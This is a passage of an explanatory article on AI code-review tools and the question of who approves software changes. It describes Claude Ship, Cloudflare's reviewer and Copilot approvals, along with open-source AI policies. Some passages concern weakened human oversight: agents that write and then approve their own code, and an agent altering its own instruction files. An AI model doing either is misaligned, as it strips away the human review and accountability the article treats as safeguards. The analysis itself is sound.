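# AI code review and the question of who approves software changes

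## Code review and the stages of development that AI now performs

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to software before it becomes part of the product. A colleague reads the new code, asks questions, points out mistakes, and then approves the change or sends it back. For decades the author and the reviewer were both people. AI systems now write much of the code at some companies, and vendors sell other AI systems that review it. In 2026 some of these tools began to approve changes as well, so a change can now go from request to release without any person reading it.

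### The path of one change

For example, customers of an online shop might want to cancel orders themselves instead of telephoning. Someone at the shop writes a specification, which is a description of what the new feature should do. It describes a cancel button that is available until the parcel leaves the warehouse and refunds the customer's card. Specifications tend to leave out cases, and this one doesn't cover customers who paid half the price with a gift voucher.

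The next stage is writing the code. The shop keeps its program in a repository, a store of files under version control. DORA's *Version control*, a guide from a research programme on software delivery, describes version control systems as a way to organise files and coordinate who creates, updates and deletes them. The author works on a separate copy and may be an engineer or a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code, runs commands and proposes changes. The lines that a change adds, removes or alters make up its diff. Anthropic makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that entered Anthropic's production code base in the second quarter of 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

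The author also writes tests, small programs that run the new code and compare the result with the expected one. A test for the shop might cancel an order and check that the refund equals the price. These tests can miss the author's own oversights, because an author who forgot about vouchers while writing the feature will probably forget them again while testing it.

The author then opens a pull request (called a "merge request" on some platforms), which is a proposed change to a code base, submitted for checking before it merges. This triggers continuous integration, or CI, the automated builds and tests that run on every proposed change. The platform that hosts the repository also enforces branch protection, a set of rules a change must meet before it can merge. These rules typically require that all tests pass and that at least one other account approves. For sensitive files, the rules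 can also name a code owner, who must approve any change to those files. The code owner can be a person or an account, including one held by a machine.

Review and approval are different acts, though they often happen in the same sitting. Review produces findings, each of which is a single problem the reviewer reports. Approval is the decision to accept the change with whatever faults remain. For example, a reviewer may find no bugs in a change to a shop's refund code and still refuse it because the shop is about to replace the whole refund system. Many organisations also apply separation of duties, the rule that people may not approve their own changes.

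Merging a change makes it part of the main code base. Two changes can each pass their tests and still break the program when combined, so busy teams use a merge queue, which tests each change again on top of the latest main version before merging it. Shopify upgraded its queue when it was merging around 400 commits (saved units of work) a day. *Build less, merge faster* (Chepanov and Dashevskii, 2026) describes how the financial technology company Plaid built a merge queue after its repository had reached hundreds of commits a day.

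Deployment puts the merged code in front of users. A careful team hides the new button behind a feature flag, a switch that turns the behaviour on or off without another deployment, and tries it on employees first. During monitoring, the team watches error rates and complaints. If something goes wrong, it turns off the flag or reverts the change, which means undoing it after the merge. A revert fully fixes a misaligned button, but if the code refunded ten thousand customers twice, a revert only prevents further losses and doesn't recover the money already paid out. Critical code is code whose failure can cause serious or irreversible harm. It includes code for refunds, authentication, data deletion and the control of medical devices.

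### What review is for, and two kinds of machine that do it

According to Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), review finds and fixes problems before release and builds a shared understanding of the code across the team. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), which describes the internet infrastructure company's own review system, lists the same two benefits. In the shop, the colleague who reads the cancel-button change may catch the voucher problem. The colleague also learns how refunds work and can fix them while the author is asleep.

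A person who reviews code looks for bugs and learns how the code works at the same time. An AI reviewer, a system that examines a pull request and reports problems, can take over the search for bugs without any colleague learning anything. Anthropic has partly accepted this. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the company's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of that program. Taken literally, the claim would be true of most large programs, because they are too big for one person to understand in full. The harder question is whether someone still understands each part.

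Automated checking is much older than language models. Rule-based static analysis examines code without running it and uses fixed rules to flag problems such as an unused variable, a value of the wrong type, or a database query built from raw user input. The same code always gives the same result, and an engineer can trace each warning to the rule behind it. Such tools can eliminate whole categories of comments from human reviewers. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou (2026) gives the example of go fmt, a program that formats Go code in one standard style, which left reviewers no reason to argue about formatting. Danjou's company, Mergify, sells tools that automate merging.

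A language model works from the text of the change and whatever surrounding code and description it receives, rather than from a fixed list of faults, so it can report problems for which nobody wrote a rule. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the company's commercial reviewer, lists what its agents look for in the context of the full code base: logic errors, security vulnerabilities, broken edge cases and subtle regressions (things that used to work and no longer do). In the shop's case, a static analyser has no rule about gift vouchers, but a language model given the payment code might detect that the refund goes to the card even when a voucher paid for half.

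AI review covers more than rule-based checks do, but a model can also be wrong in ways that a rule cannot. When Cloudflare's engineers first put a diff into a simple prompt and asked a model to find bugs, it returned vague suggestions, advice to add error handling to functions that already had it, and syntax errors that did not exist, even though a compiler can check syntax reliably. The accuracy of a reviewer can be measured by precision, the share of reported findings that are real problems, and recall, the share of real problems that get reported. Cloudflare's first attempt had poor precision. The company later built a system with up to seven specialised reviewers and a coordinating agent that removes duplicate findings and judges the severity of the rest.

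It makes sense to use both kinds of tool and to let fixed rules decide whatever they can. Some questions remain outside both. Danjou gives the example of a flawless restructuring of code for a feature that the company will drop next quarter, and holds that no AI reviewer will point out the waste. That is fair for a reviewer that receives only the code, but a model with access to the product plan could point it out.

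### Owning a stage

People often say that AI "does" a stage of development without saying who makes the decisions. Here, AI owns a stage when it makes the decision and no person checks that decision before it takes effect. Reverting a bad merge the next morning does not count as a check, because the merge has already taken effect. A manager who wrote a policy that lets a tool approve changes has not checked those changes either, because the manager never saw them.

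By this definition, AI can do nearly all the work without owning the approval. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week project in August 2026 in which Anthropic's engineers made the claude.ai website and desktop app about three times faster. Claude found the slow spots, built benchmarks, wrote the fixes, opened the pull requests and watched each deployment. People set the goals, made the judgement calls and approved all of the more than 3,000 changes, and the team reports no customer-facing incident or rollback. However, the approvals averaged more than 200 a day, and the record of an approval doesn't show how long the reviewer spent reading the change.

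People and AI can also share ownership of a single stage. The blog Second Thoughts quotes Anthropic's source control team, which still reviews every change to its system but examines the intent of the change "as opposed to reading every line of code". The team decides whether the change should happen and relies mostly on Claude and the tests to ensure that the code carries out that intent.

What a tool may do to a change is its level of authority, and there are five.

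| Level | What the tool may do | What is left to a person before the change merges |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Post findings on the pull request | Every decision |
| Block | Stop the merge while its findings remain open | Approval, and overruling a mistaken finding |
| Fix | Edit the code in response to findings | Approval of the edited change |
| Approve | Give an approval that satisfies branch protection | Starting the merge, if the team has not automated that |
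| Merge | Put the change into the main code base | Nothing, if the tool also approves |

A company can grant any one of these permissions without the others. Cloudflare's system both approves clean code and blocks merges over serious problems. A team can also let software merge changes automatically once a person has approved them, which leaves all the judgement to that person.

Mistakes at the various levels have very different consequences. A mistaken comment wastes a few minutes. A mistaken block delays good work, but an engineer will notice and overrule it. A mistaken approval goes unnoticed until the defect appears, perhaps in production. A tool that fixes a change becomes one of its authors, so if it also approves the result, the separation of duties is only nominal.

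Until recently, vendors were cautious about letting AI approve changes. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports that when Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, it said the tool would not approve pull requests, calling that "still a human call". By October, according to Wang, Anthropic's own Claude Code team was letting its lowest-risk changes merge without human approval.

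### The growth in changes

The growing volume of code is a major reason AI now performs code review. Danjou describes development as a pipeline (write, test, review, merge) in which writing was the slow step for decades. A developer who once managed perhaps two pull requests a day can produce five or six with AI, while a reviewer can still handle only as many as before. At Mergify, pull requests written by people rose from 1.3 per engineer per working day in 2023 to 2.7 in 2026. Anthropic gave a similar reason for building its reviewer. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer grew 200 per cent in a year, and that customers told the company many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely.

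*Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, published by Anthropic on 13 October 2026, explains why the company replaced Git, the standard version control system, with one of its own. It reports that the company merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. Reviewing each change for ten minutes would take about 50 people working full time at the May rate and more than 600 at the September rate.

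The comparison somewhat overstates the growth. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes the accompanying chart, on which weekday merges climbed from about 1,000 in January to 3,000 in late May and had passed 10,000 by the middle of August. In early September they were at roughly 17,000 a day, and the busiest day, 9 September, had 30,401. So the May number is an average, while the September number is close to a single day's peak. Using the early September level instead, the increase since May is closer to sevenfold than twelvefold, which is still very large for four months.

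The count also doesn't measure useful work. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that the company similarly concedes this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The difference between volume and useful work matters less for review, because even a trivial change needs some check before anyone can know that it is trivial.

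Other organisations report slower growth. At Salesforce, a business software company with 15,000 engineers, merged pull requests per developer rose 88.1 per cent in the year to July. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that code pushes (uploads of new work to a repository) rose 50 per cent in a year across the hosting platform's many customers. A company could, at some expense, double its review hours to match a doubling of changes, but it could not increase them sevenfold in a season. Anthropic expects other companies to meet the same scaling problems within six to twelve months, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」* (2026), though Anthropic also sells the agents that would cause them.

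At Anthropic, the volume of changes has already altered the order of the stages. @IT explains that thousands of changes merge in parallel, so a merge queue that locks the whole repository for each one no longer works. The company instead concentrates on automated tests that run after the merge and before deployment, and Claude repairs the resulting conflicts. In such a system, a change can be approved and merged before the combined program has passed its tests, so more of the protection has to come from the steps between the merge and the user.

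There are three competing positions on who should approve a change under these conditions. The first is that a person should approve every change, no matter how much automated checking comes before. The second is that the number of people who must approve a change should depend on its risk tier, with changes in the lowest tier allowed to merge on automated checks alone. The third and most radical is that people need not read code at all, as long as they specify what it must do, test and monitor how it behaves, and can undo changes quickly.

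## How commercial tools review, fix and approve a change

Each of these positions depends on what the tools do to a change before anyone decides whether to approve it. Most commercial review tools follow a similar sequence. An event triggers the review, agents gather context and search for problems, other agents check the findings, and the system posts those that pass.

### From the trigger to the posted comment

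A review starts when a pull request opens, when its author pushes new commits, or when somebody asks for one. Anthropic lets customers of its Code Review product choose among these for each repository. Reviewing every push multiplies the bill by the number of pushes. Outsiders usually propose changes to an open-source project from a fork, their own copy of the repository. Claude reviews those changes only when someone with write access to the original repository asks.

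Next, the system gathers context, because a changed line can break code in a file that the change doesn't touch. Anthropic's agents read the surrounding code base and two kinds of instruction file that the customer keeps in the repository. CLAUDE.md describes the project and its conventions, while REVIEW.md specifies which problems to report and how seriously to rate them. Other documents can help too. In a sample review from Anthropic's course page *AI in the PR review loop*, one finding concerns a panel that fetches insurance claims from another system every time it redraws. The code works, and the diff alone would give a reviewer no reason to object, but the project's planning file requires the panel to keep a saved copy because the other system accepts only 50 requests a second.

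Customers can also use REVIEW.md to narrow the search by capping the number of minor comments, requiring a reference to a specific line as evidence, or excluding categories of files. Anthropic's suggested exclusions include "machine-authored branches". That presumably means routine updates from older kinds of bot, because excluding everything written by coding agents might leave a team with little to review.

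Several agents then read the change at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem. Anthropic assigns more agents to large or complex changes and gives trivial ones a lighter review.

The agents' first results are only candidates, because a language model can describe a non-existent bug as fluently as a real one. A second group of agents checks each candidate against what the code does. In the version Anthropic's Claude Code team uses, the checking agents vote, and the system posts a finding only if enough of them agree, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* (2026). Voting should improve precision, but it probably reduces recall somewhat. If a real bug is so subtle that only one agent in five can follow the reasoning, the other four will vote it down.

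The system then removes duplicates and ranks the remaining findings. Anthropic uses three labels: "Important" for bugs worth fixing before the merge, "Nit" for minor points, and "Pre-existing" for bugs that were there before the change. Pre-existing bugs can be serious. Anthropic reports that when TrueNAS, which makes storage software, reorganised some encryption code, the reviewer found an older bug nearby that silently wiped the stored encryption keys on every sync.

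Finally, the system posts each finding as a comment on the relevant line, with an expandable explanation of how the agents verified it. A developer can fix the code or close the comment thread. Replying has no effect, because Claude doesn't read replies. The process takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

Code Review also reports a result alongside the project's automated tests, but that result is always "neutral", even when a review crashes or times out, so it never blocks a merge. If the customer has reached its monthly spending cap, the tool skips the review and posts a comment explaining why. This is reasonable for an advisory tool, because the change still goes to a person as before. However, if a team's reviewers have started to skim because Claude reads everything, the team may have very little protection once it reaches the cap.

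### Cloudflare's system in detail

Cloudflare tried several commercial review tools and found that many worked well but that none was flexible enough for a company of its size. It then built its own system around OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and described it in April 2026 in more detail than most vendors provide.

The system first filters out files that aren't worth reading, such as automatically generated lists of software versions. It keeps database migrations, which are scripts that change a database's structure. Tools often mark these as generated, but a mistake in one can damage stored data.

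It then decides how many agents to use. If a change touches no more than 20 files, it gets a coordinator and one general reviewer for up to ten lines, or four agents for up to 100 lines. All other changes get the full set of seven or more agents, as does a change of any size to a file whose path suggests security, such as one in a folder named "auth". Cloudflare calls these classes risk tiers, but they don't affect how many people must approve a change. About 60 per cent of reviews used the full set.

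The seven specialists cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, compliance with internal engineering rules, and the upkeep of the instruction files that coding agents read. Each has a list of problems to report and a list to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, reports ways to bypass a login and passwords written into the code, but ignores theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare found the list of problems to ignore more valuable, because without it the agents produced so many speculative warnings that developers would learn to ignore them all. But the security reviewer also ignores problems in unchanged code that the change doesn't affect, so it might not have reported a bug like the one at TrueNAS.

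The specialists pass their findings to the coordinator, which discards weak ones and checks uncertain ones against the source code. In April the coordinator ran on the strongest models Cloudflare used, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and the specialists ran on cheaper ones. The coordinator's models accounted for about 52 per cent of the cost.

Each finding is rated critical (it will cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it), a warning (a concrete risk or a measurable loss of quality) or a suggestion. The coordinator uses these ratings to decide what happens to the change.

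| Findings that remain | Decision |
|---|---|
| None, or only trivial suggestions | Approve |
| Only suggestions, or some warnings but no risk to production | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that together suggest a risk | Withdraw any earlier approval |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to production | Block the merge |

Cloudflare designed the system to favour approval, so a single warning doesn't block an otherwise clean change. The company says the system doesn't replace human review, at least with the models it had in April.

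People can override the system by writing "break glass" in a comment, which forces an approval regardless of what the agents found. This is useful for urgent repairs. Engineers did it 288 times in the first 30 days, on 0.6 per cent of merge requests, and Cloudflare is prouder of this figure than of any other. The low rate suggests that the system rarely got in the way, but it is weak evidence that the approvals were correct, because nobody needs to override an approval they wanted. It also doesn't count the findings that developers override by replying "won't fix". The system treats these as resolved, and the published rule makes no exception for critical findings. If the developer replies "I disagree" instead, the coordinator assesses the argument and either closes the thread or replies with a counterargument.

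A system that can block a merge needs a way to handle model outages. Cloudflare's system monitors each class of model separately. If one starts failing, the system switches to the previous generation from the same family, for example from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6, and after two minutes it sends a single test request to check whether the first has recovered. It switches only for temporary faults such as overload, because changing models wouldn't fix an error like a wrong password. Engineers can also turn off an entire provider, and reviews in progress switch to another within five seconds. The system stops any specialist that produces no output for a minute, and it ends the specialists' work after 25 minutes at most.

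Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests in 5,169 repositories. It reviewed each merge request 2.7 times on average, because it reviews the request again when the author pushes a correction. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds. The average review cost $1.19, for a total of about $156,000 for the month, or $3.25 per merge request.

The same number of reviews at Anthropic's average price would have cost between $2 million and $3.3 million. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since many of Cloudflare's reviews were of tiny changes or were repeat reviews, but even its full reviews averaged $1.68. Neither company has shown how many more bugs, if any, the more expensive reviews find.

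Cloudflare counted 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review, and kept the number low on purpose. In its table, the code-quality reviewer rated 6,460 of its 74,898 findings (8.6 per cent) as critical, although Cloudflare says that the security reviewer had the highest proportion, at 4 per cent. Either ordinary bugs threaten Cloudflare's services more often than security holes do, or the code-quality reviewer applies the label more readily. The difference matters because one critical finding is enough to block a merge.

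The company also lists what its reviewers regularly miss. They don't have the engineers' reasons for designing a system in a certain way. They can detect that a change alters how one program exchanges data with others, but can't confirm that someone has updated all the others. They also have trouble detecting bugs that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order.

### From comments to approvals

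When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, the product could only comment on changes. Customers that wanted it to block merges had to build that themselves. They could write a script that read the tool's published count of findings by severity and failed the automated tests if the count included an important bug. By October, @IT reports, the Claude Code team at Anthropic was using its own version, in which an open finding from either the bug review or a separate security review blocked a merge until someone fixed the problem or closed the thread with a reason.

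On 1 September, GitHub made it possible for its AI reviewer, Copilot, to approve changes. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the change is ready, but by default this opinion doesn't affect whether it can be merged. An administrator can let Copilot give formal approvals that count towards the required number, and can limit them to certain files. If the author pushes more code after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a colleague's. A team could, for example, let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but require a person to approve changes to its payment code.

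Anthropic (2026) launched Claude Ship on 23 November. It combines Code Review, which was already generally available, with two new agents in beta. PR Steward makes fixes, and Claude Approvals approves changes.

PR Steward works on a pull request after it opens. It fixes failing tests, resolves conflicts with other changes, and responds to comments from Code Review, other tools or colleagues. After each push it explains what it changed and how to undo it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*. Developers can redirect or stop it with a comment, and it cannot approve or merge anything.

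*A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes the command "/ship", which gives a developer similar help with a single change. Claude commits the developer's pending work, opens the pull request, reviews the code and fixes the findings it considers valid. It then watches the pull request for up to seven days and handles any feedback. The command leaves out files that appear to contain passwords or that set rules for Claude or the repository. A developer has to commit those by hand, which makes it harder for an agent to change its own instructions along with an ordinary feature.

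Claude opens these pull requests under the developer's name. If Claude Approvals then approves one, GitHub records a human author and a separate approver, even if Claude wrote, reviewed, corrected and approved every line.

Claude Approvals follows a policy that the team writes in plain language and keeps in the repository. The online shop's policy might let Claude approve changes to help pages and button labels, but require a person for anything that affects refunds. Claude can base its decision on findings from Code Review, on Anthropic's own classifiers, or on classifiers that the team describes in plain language. Spargo (2026) notes in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* that the policy can also specify whether the author counts as a required approver. If the author counts, a rule that requires "one human approval" may not involve a second person.

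Claude Approvals doesn't merge changes, but GitHub's auto-merge feature merges a change as soon as it meets every requirement. With auto-merge on and a suitable policy in place, a change can go from pull request to main code base without human intervention, according to Anthropic's documentation as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026).

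Anthropic's published example of Claude Ship is a small documentation fix. A customer misunderstood a page, and a product manager asked Claude whether anyone was already correcting it. Claude opened a pull request with the correction. Code Review found no reason to block it, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals passed it, and it merged the same evening. Few people would object to this use, since a bad sentence in a help page is easy to replace.

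Anthropic advises most customers to begin in observe-only mode, in which Claude Approvals reports the decisions it would have made but approves nothing. Customers whose policy relies on Code Review still pay for those reviews in this mode. Anthropic also warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", and ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* put that warning in its headline.

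Having Claude observe is sensible, but its agreement with human reviewers can be misleading. If Claude would have approved the same 500 changes that people approved, Claude may judge well, or the people may have been skimming. A better test is to check after a few weeks which of those changes caused trouble. Serious defects are rare, though, so a short trial could easily contain none.

Anthropic supports the launch with results from its Claude Code team, which merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40 per cent. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from Claude's review, because the team also used other protections.

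A team that lets its review tool approve changes, rather than only comment on them, should also reconsider the tool's settings. If the tool only comments, it makes sense to aim for few, reliable findings, because false alarms are the main drawback. Once the tool can approve, finding nothing becomes a reason to let the change through, so a threshold set high to avoid false alarms lets more bugs pass.

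### What current products may do

Several smaller companies also sell reviewers that can approve changes, but their tests for approval differ. An optional setting in Kodus' *Review Policy* makes the company's reviewer approve a pull request when it finds no issues. cubic's *Auto-approval* also requires the change to be low-risk. The feature is off by default, and customers can first try it in a "shadow mode" similar to Anthropic's observe-only mode. CodeAnt's tool can approve a change once someone has resolved all of the tool's comment threads, or customers can have it apply a risk threshold and a policy file as well. The simpler option is weak if authors can resolve the threads on their own changes, because they could then qualify for approval without fixing anything.

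Bugbot, the reviewer from the coding tool Cursor, has had less authority. It comments on each update to a pull request and can pass problems to a cloud agent for fixing, according to Cursor's documentation as copied by Tech Dev Notes (2026) in June. SpaceX bought Cursor in August and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

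CodeRabbit, Greptile, Qodo and OpenAI also sell AI reviewers, so the table below covers only part of the market. A dash means the sources named in this section do not mention that ability, though the product may still have it.

| Product | Comment | Block | Fix | Approve | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot code review | Yes | – | – | Optional, off by default | – |
| Bugbot (Grok Build, formerly Cursor) | Yes | – | Yes, through a cloud agent | – | – |
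| Claude Ship | Yes | If the customer sets it up | Yes, through PR Steward | If the team's policy allows | Through GitHub's auto-merge or merge queue |
| Kodus | Yes | Optional | – | Optional | – |
| cubic | Yes | – | – | Optional, off by default | – |
| CodeAnt | Yes | – | – | Optional | – |

The products differ less than the last column suggests. Auto-merge is a GitHub feature, so an approval from Copilot or cubic should be able to complete a merge just as one from Claude can. A coding agent may also be able to do things that the reviewer cannot. The Decoder's *Anthropic updates Claude Code with desktop features* describes a version of Claude Code that can merge pull requests on its own once the tests pass. To find out whether its code can merge without a person, a company therefore has to check its platform settings and coding agents as well as its AI reviewer.

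### One line that would have broken authentication

Before the March launch, an engineer at Anthropic changed one line in a production service. Anthropic says it was the kind of diff that normally gets a quick approval, yet it would have broken authentication, which checks who is making a request. The company hasn't published the line, but an invented example shows how a review could catch such a mistake. Suppose each request carries the user's identity in a field, and the engineer renames that field in a settings file to match a new convention.

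Opening the pull request triggers a review. One agent searches the code base for the old name and finds that the login code still uses it. Another agent, checking for security problems, finds that requests will now arrive without a recognisable identity. A checking agent opens the login code and confirms that it rejects such requests, so nobody could sign in. The system merges the two reports into one, ranks it at the top and posts it beside the changed line.

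In the real case, Code Review rated the problem critical and Anthropic fixed it before the merge. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it alone. In the invented version, a person who saw only the diff would see one reasonable name replaced by another.

With Code Review alone, the engineer could have ignored the comment and merged the change. With Claude Ship, PR Steward could respond to the finding by either restoring the old name or updating the login code. Either would make the service work again, but the right choice depends on why the engineer wanted the new name, and perhaps on whether other programs still use the old one.

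Claude Approvals would then apply the team's policy. If the policy sends every change that affects authentication to a person, Claude first has to recognise that a line in a settings file affects authentication. A rule based on file names wouldn't catch it. Under Cloudflare's rules, a one-line edit outside the security folders would get the smallest review, with two agents and a cheaper coordinator. To see that the line is risky, a classifier has to work out nearly the same thing as the agent that found the bug, so if the reviewer misses the risk, the classifier could easily miss it too. A team can avoid relying on that judgement by requiring a person to approve every change to certain services, but people would then also have to approve many harmless one-line edits.

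## The case for a person approving every change

Supporters of the first position can welcome every tool described so far. AI may search for bugs, fix them and run the tests, as long as a named person approves the change before it merges. Supporters mostly care about who decided that the change was worth having and who answers for it afterwards, so they needn't believe that people find more bugs than machines do.

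### Someone who can answer for the change

If the shop's cancel button refunds ten thousand customers twice, the owner will want to know why anyone thought the change was safe. A colleague who approved it can explain what they checked and what they assumed about vouchers. They will also remember the mistake the next time they review refund code.

*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can question a language model about its intent in this way, because the reasoning it writes out may be invented. The argument concerns models that write code, but it applies equally to a model that approves it. It is only half convincing, because people also invent reasons for what they did, and Cloudflare's coordinator can defend a finding when a developer disputes it. A more important difference is that a person has something to lose, since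 a reviewer who approves a disastrous change has to face colleagues and perhaps a manager.

Interviews with engineers suggest that this pressure affects authors too. In *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024), engineers described review by colleagues as a strong reason to meet the team's standards. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) compares this with review by a language model. When colleagues reviewed the code, the whole team shared responsibility for its quality, but when a model did, engineers felt answerable only to their own professional standards. Replacing colleagues with a model may therefore make some authors less careful before review begins.

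Reviewers also want to know who is responsible for AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners matched questions about changes written by people and by AI. If some uncertainty remained, 19.4 per cent said they would block approval of a person's change, and 43.9 per cent said they would block an AI's. The share who would pause a review because ownership was unclear was 14.6 per cent for a person's change and 29.3 per cent for an AI's. These are self-reports, and the paper also cites an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling code as AI-written had no clear effect on whether they accepted it.

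*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that several practitioners expected human review to continue because of legal exposure, and adds that a tool can't bear responsibility. However, a customer who loses money will usually pursue the company, whoever approved the change. A human approval may help the company show that it took care, but only if that person reviewed the change carefully.

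### Whether the change should exist

A change can work perfectly and still be a mistake. GitHub's *The cost of saying yes has changed*, from July 2026, observes that writing a small feature used to take the most work, but now the meeting about whether to write it usually does. Owning the code is no less work than before, because someone still has to test it, think through the unusual cases and maintain it once customers depend on it. A person willing to refuse a feature becomes more valuable when an agent can add one in ten minutes.

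One could object that maintainers should refuse unwanted changes before anyone writes the code. Docusaurus, an open-source tool for building documentation sites, now requires contributors to agree on significant changes with the team first. Its maintainers had received thousand-line, obviously AI-generated pull requests for features nobody had requested.

But an early decision covers only what the specification mentions. The shop's specification left out vouchers, so the person or AI writing the code has to decide where that money goes, and approval is the last chance to notice the decision before it takes effect. This is a good reason for a person to decide, but it isn't clearly a reason for them to read the code. A good AI reviewer could report that the change refunds vouchers to the customer's card, and a manager who can't program could reject that in a few seconds.

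### GitHub's argument and GitHub's products

GitHub argued for this position in 2025 in *Code review in the age of AI*, whose subtitle promises that developers "will always own the merge button". The company describes the pull request as a social contract under which nothing ships until a person is willing to take responsibility for it. In interviews with developers about how they review, it found that those who ran Copilot on their own code before opening a pull request cut the back-and-forth with reviewers by about a third. Yet GitHub concluded that even as models improved, people would still be the ones to choose between designs, teach junior colleagues, and ask "Should we even build this?"

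GitHub's products have since moved away from requiring human approval. Until March 2026, a person had to click a button to run automated workflows on a pull request from Copilot's coding agent, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that removes this step. In September, GitHub added an option to count Copilot's approval towards the required number of approvals.

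GitHub also offers Agent Merge. According to its documentation for the Copilot app, a developer turns it on for a pull request, and Copilot then fixes whatever is blocking the change and merges it "as soon as GitHub allows". The developer therefore agrees to merge code that the agent may not have written yet. By 30 November, GitHub was telling customers that human reviewers "can't read every line" of the growing volume of code, in a post collected in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026).

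The defaults still follow the 2025 argument. Copilot only comments unless an administrator lets it approve changes, and enterprise administrators can keep approvals off everywhere. Under a sensible rule in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who asks Copilot to write a change can't supply the required approval, so someone else has to. But GitHub's September announcement contains no exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote. If a repository lets Copilot approve those too, Copilot can approve a change even though the only person who has read it can't.

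So developers control the merge button only if their administrators let them. GitHub hasn't refuted its earlier argument, and the September announcement doesn't discuss the three human tasks. The best defence of the new option is probably that correcting a typo in a help page requires none of these tasks.

### What open-source projects require

The problem is worse for open-source maintainers, because anyone on the internet can send them code. Robles and German (2026) explain in *You can contribute if you* that the effort of writing a contribution used to act as a filter. Even a weak contribution showed that the sender cared enough to spend an evening on it and might be worth teaching. AI removes most of that effort, so maintainers receive more changes and learn less from each about the person who sent it.

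Few projects have responded by banning AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub.

| What the policy does | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Forbids it | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose their use of AI | 48.8% |
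| Holds the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

None of the 281 states that contributors are not accountable. A few projects are lenient about whether contributors understand their code, and one tells them they needn't fully understand every line their agent writes. Only 245 of the 2,000 repositories had a policy, so the sample leaves out most projects.

These figures support human approval less strongly than they appear to, because most of the rules concern the person who submits a change and presuppose that a human maintainer will decide whether to accept it. Only some projects have rules about the decision itself. The Linux distribution Fedora's *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) forbids using AI as the "sole or final arbiter" of a substantive or subjective judgement on a contribution, but allows automated tests and spam filters. Rocky Linux's *AI contribution policy*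 has the same wording.

Fedora's rule also makes the human who authorises accepting a change accountable for that decision, "even if implemented by an automated system". The rule could cover a maintainer who approves each change and lets software merge it. It might also cover one who authorised a bot months ago, at least for changes that need no substantive judgement.

The compiler project LLVM is stricter. It bans agents that act in its repositories without human approval, and it doesn't allow review tools to post comments that no person has checked. Contributors must read everything their tools produce and be able to answer questions about it. They may not use AI to fix problems marked as good first issues, since the project keeps those for newcomers to learn from. LLVM has made one exception, for a bot that maintains build files.

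The Linux kernel project treats disclosing AI use as separate from taking responsibility for the code. Under its *AI Coding Assistants* document, an AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify that a contribution meets the project's licensing terms. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

Disclosure has proved harder to maintain. The kernel project used to ask for a tag naming the AI model. Brauner (2026), in a patch to simplify attribution, proposed replacing the name with "LLM" because naming products gave their makers free advertising. Another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to drop the tag entirely, since many people ignored it and nobody had explained what the information was for. Pinchart (2026) noted in a reply on the kernel mailing list that a separate kernel document would still call for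 disclosure. The tag has since disappeared from the guide, but the rule on responsibility remains.

Labels can matter, though. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* describes a patch that an experienced kernel maintainer submitted without revealing that an AI had written all of it. The patch worked but slowed the kernel down, and neither review nor testing caught the slowdown. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, admitted that reviewers hadn't examined the patch properly, partly because it had no label. Supporters of disclosure can cite the case, but sceptics of human approval can cite it too, because a human was responsible for the patch at every step.

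Rahman and colleagues cite a study that associates the policies with more disclosure and more extensive discussion during review, but neither result shows that fewer defects got through.

### Separation of duties and three standards

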